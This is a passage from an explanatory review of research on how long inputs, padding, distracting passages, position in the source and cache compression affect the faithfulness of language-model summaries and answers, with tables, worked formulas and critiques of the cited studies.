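| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7 | 68.0 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

None of the four declined as sharply as GLM 4.6. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku missed many more of the planted facts at full length, but their faithfulness fell by only one and five points respectively. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of length, because the average for all lengths includes the longest. It also provides little evidence about short texts, because Gemini's shortest input was about 100,000 tokens. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter versions by summarising the novels, so the wording around the planted facts changed along with the length.

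### Adding documents and asking for a new summary

Wan and colleagues gave a model one document to summarise, then added the rest of a set one document at a time, asking for a new summary after each addition. Most sets had five documents, which for scientific papers meant five sections of the same paper. MiniCheck, the small checking model, scored each summary against the documents supplied up to that point.

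For research papers from PubMed and arXiv, faithfulness fell as the input grew, then began to recover. For news stories, it rose steadily as the input grew for most models. For sets of short scientific texts, averaging about 800 words in total, it was highest near the shortest input lengths. Wan and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain length, models attend mostly to the last documents and summarise those more accurately.

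The scoring method alone could produce some of the recovery. Because MiniCheck kept each sentence's best score across the documents, an unsupported sentence had more chances to pass as the set grew. Suppose 20 per cent of the sentences are unsupported, and the checker passes every supported sentence but also wrongly passes an unsupported one 5 per cent of the time for each document. With one document, the measured faithfulness is 81 per cent. With five, it is 84.5 per cent if the mistakes are independent, even though the summaries are no better. This cannot explain why the scores first fell, but it makes the later rise weaker evidence that the summaries improved.

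In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), Yang, Yoon and colleagues measured the faithfulness of summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote of Wikipedia text. GPT-4 judged the sentences against the source. The input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 1,000:

| Input (tokens) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
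| Faithfulness (%) | 83.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |

The scores show no downward trend as the input gets longer, and the longest input has the highest score. A separate measure in the same paper, which splits the summaries into atomic claims, gives lower scores that also change little, from about 72 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 70 per cent at 8,000.

However, the summaries grew along with the input. They could be up to 30 per cent as long as the input, so their limit rose from about 300 tokens to about 2,400. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if only the source grew. Yang and colleagues found that errors were concentrated near the end of the summaries, but that concerns position in the output more than the size of the input.

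Roig appears to have found a strong effect of length, and the summarisation studies a weak or inconsistent one, but their input lengths do not overlap. The longest sets in the document-adding experiment averaged about 7,600 words, or roughly 10,000 tokens, less than a third of Roig's shortest input. All the results could be correct if length has little effect up to 10,000 tokens and a large effect, for some models, beyond 100,000.

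The tasks differ as well. When Llama 3.1 8B summarises a Wikipedia article, it can build most of the summary from the sentences that are easiest to restate, and a longer article has more of them. It can't choose what to address when it answers a trap question. The measures also detect different errors. Suppose a model given a long input starts to invent answers whenever it is asked for a missing detail, but still summarises accurately. Its fabrication rate on Roig's test would rise steeply, while its faithfulness score on a summary would stay the same.

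The evidence at 32,000 tokens and above is mostly indirect, and settling the matter would require running the summarisation experiment at those lengths. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that faithfulness scores for summaries of whole books ranged from 0.151 to 0.674, much lower than in studies of short texts. But those studies used different texts and different scoring. The human readers in FABLES gave book summaries much higher marks, so part of the gap may be due to a checker that was too strict or made mistakes.

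### Adding only padding

The best-known padding test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. Most recent models score almost perfectly, but the question and the hidden sentence usually share key words, so the model can succeed by matching them.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) ran harder versions of the hidden-sentence test on 18 models, at eight input lengths and with the sentence in 11 positions. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the hidden answer was to write every week. In some versions, the question and answer shared fewer words. The models could still answer these when the input was short, but their accuracy fell faster as the input grew. Since the question and answer stayed the same, the added text must have caused the drop.

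Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but do not answer the question, such as advice from a college professor or the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew with the length of the input. With distractors present, the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often said they could find no answer.

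A more realistic test used questions about long chat histories. Each model answered 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer when given the full history. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although both were there. So length can cause omission as well as hallucination, and a model that is cautious about one may be more prone to the other.

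Chroma got the puzzling result that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the text made sense. Because real documents make sense, a test with jumbled or meaningless padding could underestimate the difficulty of a real report. Chroma has a commercial interest in the subject because its business is retrieval, the software that finds relevant passages so that a model need not receive everything, but it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

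In the chat test, a model might do worse with the long version only because it fails to find the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They inserted padding between the facts and the question in short problems on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the facts and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24 per cent lower than without the padding.

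Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. Llama and Mistral, both small models, still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 spaces. They also lost accuracy when Du and colleagues put all the spaces first and placed the facts right next to the question. Larger commercial models were affected much less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 3 on programming and 1 on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 scored 6 points higher on arithmetic with the spaces than without them. The results for Claude are hard to use because the paper prints identical figures for it on two tasks.

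In the strictest version of their experiment, Du and colleagues masked the padding, which excluded it from the model's calculation and left only the gap between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell, and Llama lost 50 points both on programming and on a task that required adding three numbers. They concluded that length itself harms performance, even without distracting text.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, small models look up a value in inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens. With neutral padding, four of the five models stayed at least 97 per cent accurate, although this result extends to 32,000 tokens for only one of them and to 4,000 for the others. When statements in the same format as the answer replaced the padding, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 tokens and above. Masking 32,000 tokens of neutral padding lowered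 accuracy by 46 points, but the same padding did not lower it when the model could see it, so masking itself seems to reduce accuracy. The earlier experiment hints at this too, because Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked padding and only 19 with visible spaces.

The objection undermines the masking result but not the losses with visible spaces. Looking up a value is also easier than solving a problem with it, so neutral padding might do harm only when the model has to reason. The result about similar statements probably matters more for someone with a real document. Unlike neutral padding, a 400-page council report is full of other streets, trials and percentages, and each is a possible wrong answer to a question about Mill Street. Roig also lengthened the inputs by adding documents of the same general kind, which may be why some models did so badly on them.

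Newer models do not escape the effect of padding. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and all five wrote less of it with Shakespeare in the input:

| | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, with padding (%) | Change in length of reasoning |
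|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |

Two of the models, examined more closely, lost accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems. Their reasoning mentioned the plays briefly, if at all, and dismissed them as irrelevant, so the plays did not seem to confuse them. The models wrote slightly less reasoning before their first answer and much less after it, where they would normally check that answer. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that a model had almost finished, cut the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue with different amounts of padding. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases with no padding and in 46 per cent with 16,000 tokens of padding. Words such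 as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a second check, also became less common with the padding.

If the same happens with summaries, a reasoning model would be less likely to catch its own mistakes when the source is long. These studies did not test this, and summarising a document differs from solving a mathematics problem in that most of the input is relevant.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. For example, if padding makes eight of 100 correct answers wrong and eight wrong answers correct, 16 answers have changed but accuracy has not. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found such changes in recent OpenAI models when the input included 10 to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text. One measure of the disruption kept growing over the whole range for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5.

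*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) asked leading models to reproduce strings made from two symbols and lists of up to 500 items. Even at copying, every model became less accurate as the input grew, and text with many repeated parts was especially difficult. The output grew too, so these tests do not isolate the effect of input length. They are still relevant to summarisation because summaries often have to copy names and figures exactly, and long tables contain many near-repetitions.

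### When the text does not contain the answer

Giving the model less text can also leave out the evidence it needs. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible answer from the information in it. The answer need not be correct, since the text may be wrong. If the question is what the Mill Street trial showed, page 212 of the council report is sufficient, but the first 50 pages are not, even if they mention Mill Street many times.

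Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer them. Its classifications matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 examples. They then tested several models on three sets of questions, supplying passages from web pages or Wikipedia. The largest models usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. This problem was worse for questions that required connecting several facts.

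The models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. The share declined fell from 100 to 19 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84 to 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34 to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of the drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of related text may make a model overconfident. If so, a student who pastes in the wrong chapter could get a worse result than one who pastes in nothing, because the model is more likely to decline when it has no text.

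The models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the text they received was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the passages filled the one gap in what they had learned. Other questions were yes-or-no, which a guess will get right half the time. These correct answers are still a problem for anyone who wants to know what a document says, because if a model answers a question about chapter 9 from memory, a reader will reasonably assume that the answer came from the pages they supplied.

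All these models are about two years old, and a current one may decline more often. Joren and colleagues also note that they studied questions, not summaries. They give the example of a request to summarise reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, when the supplied reviews might not be of five-star hotels, or of hotels at all. A model can nearly always satisfy a plain request to summarise, so the risk appears when the request names something specific that the text may not contain.

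Unhelpful passages do less harm when the answer appears more than once, so they are a greater risk for a fact that a long report mentions only once. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. One condition used five good passages, and the other replaced two of them with passages that looked relevant but lacked the answer. Among the questions the models chose to answer, the share with an exactly correct answer fell only from 56.9 to 54.9 per cent. Both conditions had about the same amount of text, so the small drop came from the passages' quality.

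### How the two effects combine

Suppose that software picks the n passages most likely to be relevant to a question and gives them to a model. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = s(n) × a(n) + (1 − s(n)) × g(n)

where s(n) is the chance that the passages contain the evidence, a(n) is the model's accuracy when they do, and g(n) is its chance of being right without them, from memory or by luck. As n grows, s(n) rises, but more slowly each time, because the best passages came first. If extra text distracts the model, a(n) falls. Here are invented values, with g fixed at 20 per cent:

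| Passages | Evidence present (%) | Accuracy when present (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 95 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 93 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 84 | 85 | 74.6 |
| 50 | 86 | 75 | 67.3 |

The best number of passages in this example is about 10. With fewer, the evidence is too often missing, and with more, the model uses it less well. If the model's accuracy stayed at 95 per cent for any amount of text, the last column would keep rising, to 84.5 per cent at 50 passages, and cost would be the only reason to supply fewer.

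Some evidence supports both halves of the curve. Joren and colleagues cut off their source texts at 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. The share of questions with sufficient text rose modestly between the first two limits and hardly at all between the last two. Du and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy on a test that mixes the needed documents with others. On the harder of two sets of questions, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with 4,000 tokens, 71.4 with 8,000, 68.4 with 32,000 and 63.2 with 128,000. On the easier set, it fell only from 90.4 to 88.2 per cent over the same range. Du and colleagues also cite several retrieval studies from 2024 in which performance levelled off or declined as the number of documents grew.

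The best amount of text therefore depends on the model and the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99 per cent of the planted facts in a million tokens of Balzac, so a shorter input could hardly have helped it find more. GLM 4.6 would have invented far fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than at 200,000. More text should help with questions that need several facts from different places, because a short extract is less likely to contain all of them, but long inputs also harm the answers to these questions most.

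Du and colleagues split the task into two steps. The model first copies the relevant passages from the long input, then answers the question from a new prompt containing only the question and those passages. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral's score on school arithmetic from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained 4 points at most, and nothing on the easier questions at 128,000 tokens. If the model misses a relevant passage in the first step, the second prompt has too little evidence, and the model may invent what is missing.

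For a general summary, there may be no small set of right passages to copy. If a student asks what the Mill Street trial showed, the model needs only one page of the report, and the other 399 can only make the answer harder to find. But a summary of the whole report needs something from most of the chapters, so removing any page risks leaving something out.

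## Analyses of position and attention inside long summaries

A single faithfulness score for a summary doesn't show which parts of the source the model handled badly or which parts of the summary contain the mistakes. Some researchers therefore score each part separately. Others examine the model's attention, the calculation that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one.

### How attention spreads over a long input

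A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every step, a head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each earlier token, the key. The comparison gives token i a score sᵢ, which the head converts into a weight:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Each token also has a third list of numbers, its value, and the head outputs the average of these values, weighted by aᵢ. The weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

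Suppose that k tokens contain the evidence for a sentence and all have the score s + D, while n other tokens have the score s. The evidence then receives the share

k·exp(s + D) / (k·exp(s + D) + n·exp(s)) = k·exp(D) / (k·exp(D) + n)

because exp(s) cancels. Take k = 50, a little more than the sentence with Adeyemi's warning in the Tarnbridge report, and D = 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the evidence counts for as much as 7,421 ordinary tokens. That is plenty in a short text and very little in a long one:

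| Other tokens (n) | Share of the evidence, D = 5 | Share of the evidence, D = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 65% | 98% |
| 32,000 | 19% | 88% |
| 128,000 | 5% | 66% |

The middle column shows the evidence's share of attention falling as the surrounding text grows, even though the evidence itself stays the same. The right-hand column shows why this dilution is only an illustration. Training can widen the gap D between relevant and irrelevant tokens, and D needn't grow much. To offset 32 times as much text, it has to rise by the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5.

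Real attention heads also differ: one may give nearly all its weight to the evidence while another spreads its weight evenly. Later layers may be able to use even a small share. With D = 5, the evidence would receive 0.7 per cent of the weight in a million tokens, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99 per cent of the facts planted in a Balzac text of that length. Either its gap is much wider than 5, or it can find facts that receive much less than half the weight.

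The same formula shows how competing material can do more harm than length. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 other tokens describe closures of other streets and score only one point below the evidence. The share for Mill Street drops from 65 to 19 per cent, the same drop that 28,000 additional neutral tokens would cause. This fits the finding in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that statements resembling the answer lowered accuracy much more than neutral padding did.

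The formula has no term for position, so the 50 tokens get the same share on page 2, 212 or 399. Dilution alone therefore cannot explain why models handle some parts of a text better than others.

### Where the evidence stands in the source

Studies of question answering found that models often use information at the beginning and end of the input better than information in the middle, a positional bias known as "lost in the middle". Wan and colleagues tested whether summaries are also less faithful to the middle of their sources.

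Wan and colleagues first had to separate how accurately a summary treats each document from how much it says about that document. Suppose a summary of five documents has five sentences, each describing a different document accurately. If a checker compares the whole summary with the third document alone, only one sentence passes and the summary scores 20 per cent, although it contains no errors. They avoided this by matching each sentence with the document that best supported it and scoring it against that document.

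On four of the six collections, faithfulness scores formed a U, with the middle documents scoring lower than the first or last. Mixtral was different, especially on arXiv research papers, where it was most faithful to the beginning. In sets of ten news stories that partly contradict one another, the trend was closer to a straight line, possibly because the prompt asked the models to synthesise the stories. The sixth collection, SummHay, has sets of 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle of these sets, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it.

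The matching method assigns even an invented sentence, which comes from no document, to whichever document scores highest. Part of the curve may therefore reflect chance resemblances between invented sentences and particular documents.

A second test moved the documents themselves. Wan and colleagues ranked the documents in each set by their similarity to a reference summary, then placed the most similar ones first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores were:

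| Collection | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news stories) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (short scientific texts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle. This holds for the news stories and the short scientific texts, but for both kinds of research paper the middle placement scored highest. They also point out that placing the important documents in the middle changed scores the most relative to the original order, by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.4 for placing them first and 3.2 for placing them last. However, this average counts gains and losses alike, so the improvements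 on research papers make the middle placement look more harmful.

Position made little difference overall in the first four collections, which average between 800 and 5,800 words per set. The mean scores for the three placements are 85.4, 84.2 and 85.7. In SummHay, position made a difference of 22 points, with the lowest score at the beginning and a slightly higher one in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end of the input once it becomes very long. A false sentence has more chances to pass the check when the source is long, but this cannot explain the gap because the checker compared each summary with the same documents whatever their order.

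The SummHay result comes from one collection, one model that is now old, and an automatic checker. Still, if someone is combining several long documents and one matters most, putting that one last takes no extra effort. A prompt can also tell the model to focus on a particular part, though GPT-4o often failed to follow such prompts for the middle documents.

### The last fifth of the summary

To study the effect of position in the output, Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five equal parts, split the sentences into atomic claims, and used MiniCheck to score the claims against the source. The results below are for their long summaries of Wikipedia text, averaged over inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The drop is the average score of the first four parts minus the score of the last.

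| Faithfulness (%) | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 82 | 79 | 80 | 75 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 82 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85 | 83 | 84 | 83 | 79 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 81 | 81 | 78 | 76 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 84 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scored by people | 91 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 70 | 16.5 |

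Yang and colleagues call the pattern "hallucinate at the last". It appeared in every model in the table except Qwen, and the larger Llama model was hardly better than the smaller one. *From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) also found that hallucinations were more likely towards the end of summaries that combine several documents.

The last row is the most informative because people found a drop three times as large as MiniCheck did. A checker that makes many mistakes in both directions makes real differences look smaller, so the drops reported for the other models may also be underestimates.

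The drop was not clearly larger for longer sources. In the human scores, it was 22 points for inputs of both 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and it ranged from 7 to 25 points for lengths in between, with no obvious trend. For summaries of 100 to 200 words, the automatic scores also fell by similar amounts at the two input lengths.

The length of the summary seems to matter more, at least by MiniCheck's scores. When models other than Qwen wrote about 45 sentences on an 8,000-token text, faithfulness near the end of the summary dropped below 70 per cent. The long summaries grew with their sources, though, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of summary length from that of source length. Yang and colleagues also removed summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, but models often produced them at these lengths and users would still see them.

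The least faithful part of a summary can come before the last. With 12,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80, 79, 66, 63 and 69 per cent in the five parts, so its lowest score was in the fourth. The paper reports a drop of 9.5 points for this case, but its own scores give a drop of 3.

One possible cause is that models tend to finish with a general remark, such as "Overall, the trial reflects Tarnbridge's commitment to sustainable transport", which the source may not support. In a seven-sentence summary, such a remark makes up most of the last fifth. In a 45-sentence summary, the last fifth has nine sentences, so a single unsupported remark could lower its score by about 11 points at most. That would be half of the 22-point drop that people found at 8,000 tokens, and something else would have to explain the rest.

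These results do not necessarily contradict those of Wan and colleagues, who generally found that summaries represent the end of the source faithfully. The last sentence of a summary may be a conclusion drawn from the whole text, or a minor point from the middle that the model had not yet used, rather than a description of the last page. Researchers could test this by recording where each sentence appears in the summary and where its evidence appears in the source.

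### Possible causes of late errors

Yang and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that summaries naturally begin with the main points and leave less important, harder material for the end. If so, summaries written by people should also get worse towards the end. They compared human-written and Llama summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with inputs of around 2,000 tokens. The faithfulness of Llama's summaries fell steadily to below 60 per cent in the last part, while that of the human summaries dipped around the middle and then recovered.

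The order of material is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, people and models end their summaries with different material, and a person with nothing left to report can stop, while a model asked for a fixed number of words has to keep writing.

The second explanation, a shift in attention, came from research on models that describe images. Several studies found more hallucinations late in the descriptions and attributed them to the models attending more to the text already written and less to the image. Yang and colleagues divided the source and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the average attention weights for the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the average for the last sentence was nearly three times that for the other two. In Qwen, all three were similar.

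The paper describes this measure in one place as attention to the final sentence and in another as how much each block contributed to generating that sentence. Only the second description fits how these models work, because most of the text comes before the final sentence and cannot attend to it. On that reading, Llama relied more on its own earlier text as it approached the end.

Yang and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadiness to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. When they switched the window off, the drop generally grew, in one case by more than nine points. But the window was 16,000 tokens wide, and the longest input and summary together came to about 10,400, so switching it off should have had no effect. The changes probably came from some other difference between the runs.

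Gemma is a better test of the idea because many of its layers use an attention window of only 1,024 tokens. Its faithfulness still dropped by almost five points at the end of its summaries.

Even the contrast between models is uncertain. In a second set of scores, in the paper's appendix, the last part of Qwen's long summaries is the worst at seven of eight input lengths, with an average drop of about 7 points. Mistral 7B is the exception, with an average drop of under 1 point. The appendix lists Vectara's HHEM as the checker instead of MiniCheck, which may explain the reversal, and Qwen's settings may also have differed. Stronger evidence is needed to explain late errors by something specific to Qwen.

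The researchers also tested four ways of reducing the drop in faithfulness, using Llama 3.1 8B and 7,000-token inputs. Without any of them, the drop was 10.3 points. Summarising the document in pieces and then merging the summaries helped most. A method that saves time by calculating only some of the attention weights reduced the drop to 7 points, and a version of Llama trained to write long texts reduced it to 6.5. The trained version wrote about 3,300 words on average, four times as many as ordinary Llama, so a longer summary does not necessarily have a larger drop.

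The fourth method, context-aware decoding, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the source, and favours the tokens that the source makes more likely. It raised the score of each of the first four parts by 2 to 8 points but left the last at 64 per cent, so the drop grew to 15.8 points even though the summaries were more faithful overall. If late errors occurred only because the source had lost influence, the method should have helped most at the end.

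### What a link with attention can prove

When a model attends more to its own summary and the summary becomes less faithful, the shift in attention may have caused the loss of faithfulness, or a third factor may have caused both. For example, the model may have already used every clear fact in the source. Its next sentences would then tend to elaborate on earlier ones, so it would attend to them, and the new sentences would tend to go beyond the source. Forcing its attention back to the source would achieve little in that case, because no clear facts would be left to report.

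Attention weights also do not measure influence directly. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz tested four models on four tasks, replacing the models' internal representations of earlier tokens with random numbers. This often had little effect on performance when done in the last 30 to 50 per cent of the layers, but could reduce performance to chance when done in earlier ones. A large attention weight in a late layer may therefore have very little effect on the output, so a chart that averages attention over many layers can be misleading.

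*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention gets stuck on particular words just before a hallucination, and it uses this pattern to compute a warning score. The score can be useful for detection even if the stuck attention only accompanies the error and doesn't cause it. To prevent errors, researchers need to know what happens when they change the attention and keep everything else the same.

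*ART* (2026) proposes a change of this kind. It finds that the early layers of language models mostly spread attention evenly over the whole text, and argues that this can cause hallucinations because the model does not focus on what is relevant. Its remedy, which requires no training, replaces this even pattern with one concentrated on nearby tokens. Near the end of a long summary, however, the nearby tokens are the model's own text. If attention to that text were harmful in every layer, the remedy should make the endings of long summaries worse. Both accounts could be right if the harm arises only in certain layers or heads.

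### How a summary can drift away from its source

Each new token depends partly on the output so far, so an early error or digression can lead to others. By its fortieth sentence, a summary may contain a thousand tokens, and the model has no separate record marking a wrong statement among them as less reliable than the source.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce more errors late in a summary. Say that each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong until the first error, and a 15 per cent chance from then on. The chance that claim t is wrong is

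p(t) = 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹

which is 5 per cent for the first claim, 8.7 per cent for the tenth and 12.7 per cent for the thirtieth. The numbers are invented, but the model in this example never loses access to the source. Its errors increase only because earlier errors encourage later ones.

*Know When To Stop* found semantic drift, the switch from correct to incorrect facts, in Wikipedia-style biographies written by models. Stopping the models early made the text more accurate but less informative. The models relied on what they had learned in training, so a model might have gone wrong because it ran out of facts about the person. A model summarising a document has the facts in its input throughout, so late errors in summaries need a different explanation, unless the model was asked for a longer summary than the source can fill.

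Faithfulness sometimes recovered after falling, which would not happen if errors only accumulated. Llama's scores rose again after the fourth part when the input was 12,000 tokens long, and Qwen often did worst in the middle of its long summaries and better towards the end. A new section of the source, with new names and events, may help the model follow the text again. Some passages may also be harder to summarise than others, regardless of their position.

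To separate these explanations, researchers could take a summary with an error in its third sentence, correct that sentence, and let the model continue from both versions, keeping the source, length and position identical. If the corrected version led to fewer later errors, the difference would show how much the first mistake had contributed. If both versions deteriorated equally, something else would have to be the cause, such as the requested length.

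### Compressing the stored source

Software that runs language models stores each token's keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B at the usual 16-bit precision, it takes about 131,000 bytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model itself. To save memory, some systems compress the cache, often by discarding entries that appear unimportant.

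*Anchoring the Cache* (Fu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, aggressive compression raised hallucination scores for summaries of long texts to 3.36 times those of the uncompressed model. Readers cannot tell from this ratio alone how common the errors were, because a rise from 2 to 6.7 per cent and a rise from 10 to 33.6 per cent would both give a ratio of about 3.36.

Compression can harm a summary in two ways. It may discard evidence, so that text in the user's document is no longer fully available to the model. It can also change the balance between the source and the summary. If a model has written 1,000 tokens about a 32,000-token source, its own text makes up 3 per cent of the stored tokens. If the software then keeps only a tenth of the source and all of the summary, that share rises to 24 per cent.

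HalluKV, the remedy that Fu and colleagues propose, addresses the second problem. Some attention heads, known as retrieval heads, specialise in finding important information in the source. As the model writes, HalluKV removes selected entries for the generated text from these heads' caches, so that their attention stays on what is left of the source. The other heads can still use the summary so far, which the model needs to write connected sentences.

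HalluKV lowered hallucination scores by up to 5.48 points on average for Llama 3 8B, and scores improved in other models too. This result is better evidence about cause than the attention measurements in Llama and Qwen, because the researchers changed what the heads could attend to. But it applies to models whose stored source has already been cut down, and the same change might do less for a model that still has all of it. HalluKV also cannot restore evidence that compression has discarded, so it would not recover Adeyemi's warning if the entries for it were gone.

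## Experiments that replace the text with summaries

Summarising a long source in stages means the model doesn't have to process all of it at once. But every stage after the first works from text that a model wrote. If an early stage omits a fact or gets one wrong, later stages can't restore or correct it because they don't have the source text.

### Two procedures from book summarisation

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted to summarise whole novels with versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens. Later researchers call their procedure hierarchical merging:

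1. Split the book into chunks that fit in the context window.
2. Have the model summarise each chunk separately.
3. Join several neighbouring summaries and have the model summarise the result.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new summaries until only one is left.

Each summary was usually a tenth to a fifth the length of its input, and books of several hundred thousand words needed up to four rounds of summarising.

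A chunk from the middle of a book can be hard to interpret alone, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model summaries of the preceding chunks. This did not always help. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage", and later rounds of summarisation received this mistaken summary. Wu and colleagues also warn that a theme that builds up gradually, such as growing resentment, can disappear if each detail is too minor for a chapter summary.

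People who had read the books gave just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and just over 15 per cent a score of 5. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from round to round. The scores were for overall quality, so they do not give a hallucination rate.

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, merged summaries with prompts alone, without the special training. They compared this with a second procedure, incremental updating:

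1. Split the book into chunks, as before.
2. Have the model summarise the first chunk.
3. Give the model this running summary together with the next chunk, and ask for an updated summary.
4. If the summary has grown past its limit, have the model compress it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the end of the book.

Updating lets the model read each chunk with some knowledge of what came before, but the model also has to choose what to delete before it knows how the book ends. The books in this study averaged 190,000 tokens, or 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens. A summary limit of 900 tokens leaves an average of fewer than ten tokens per chunk.

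Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books and marked whatever confused them, such as a character who appeared without explanation. They marked 840 problems in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. They preferred the updated summary's level of detail in 83 per cent of comparisons and the merged summary's in 11 per cent, but overall they preferred the merged summary by 54 to 44 per cent. The annotators worked without the books, so they could judge the summaries' coherence but not their faithfulness.

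Updated summaries were more coherent when there were fewer updates. With Claude 2, increasing the chunk size from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens cut a typical book from 93 chunks to three, and the share of sentences free of coherence errors rose from 78.6 to 90.9 per cent. For merged summaries, the share hardly changed, going from 91.1 to 90.3 per cent.

The type of failure may also depend on chunk size. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often wrote vague sentences about the characters' resilience and determination when given small chunks. Claude 2 rarely did so with large chunks, but its summary of a family saga left out the entire story of the first generation. Because the models also differed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of chunk size.

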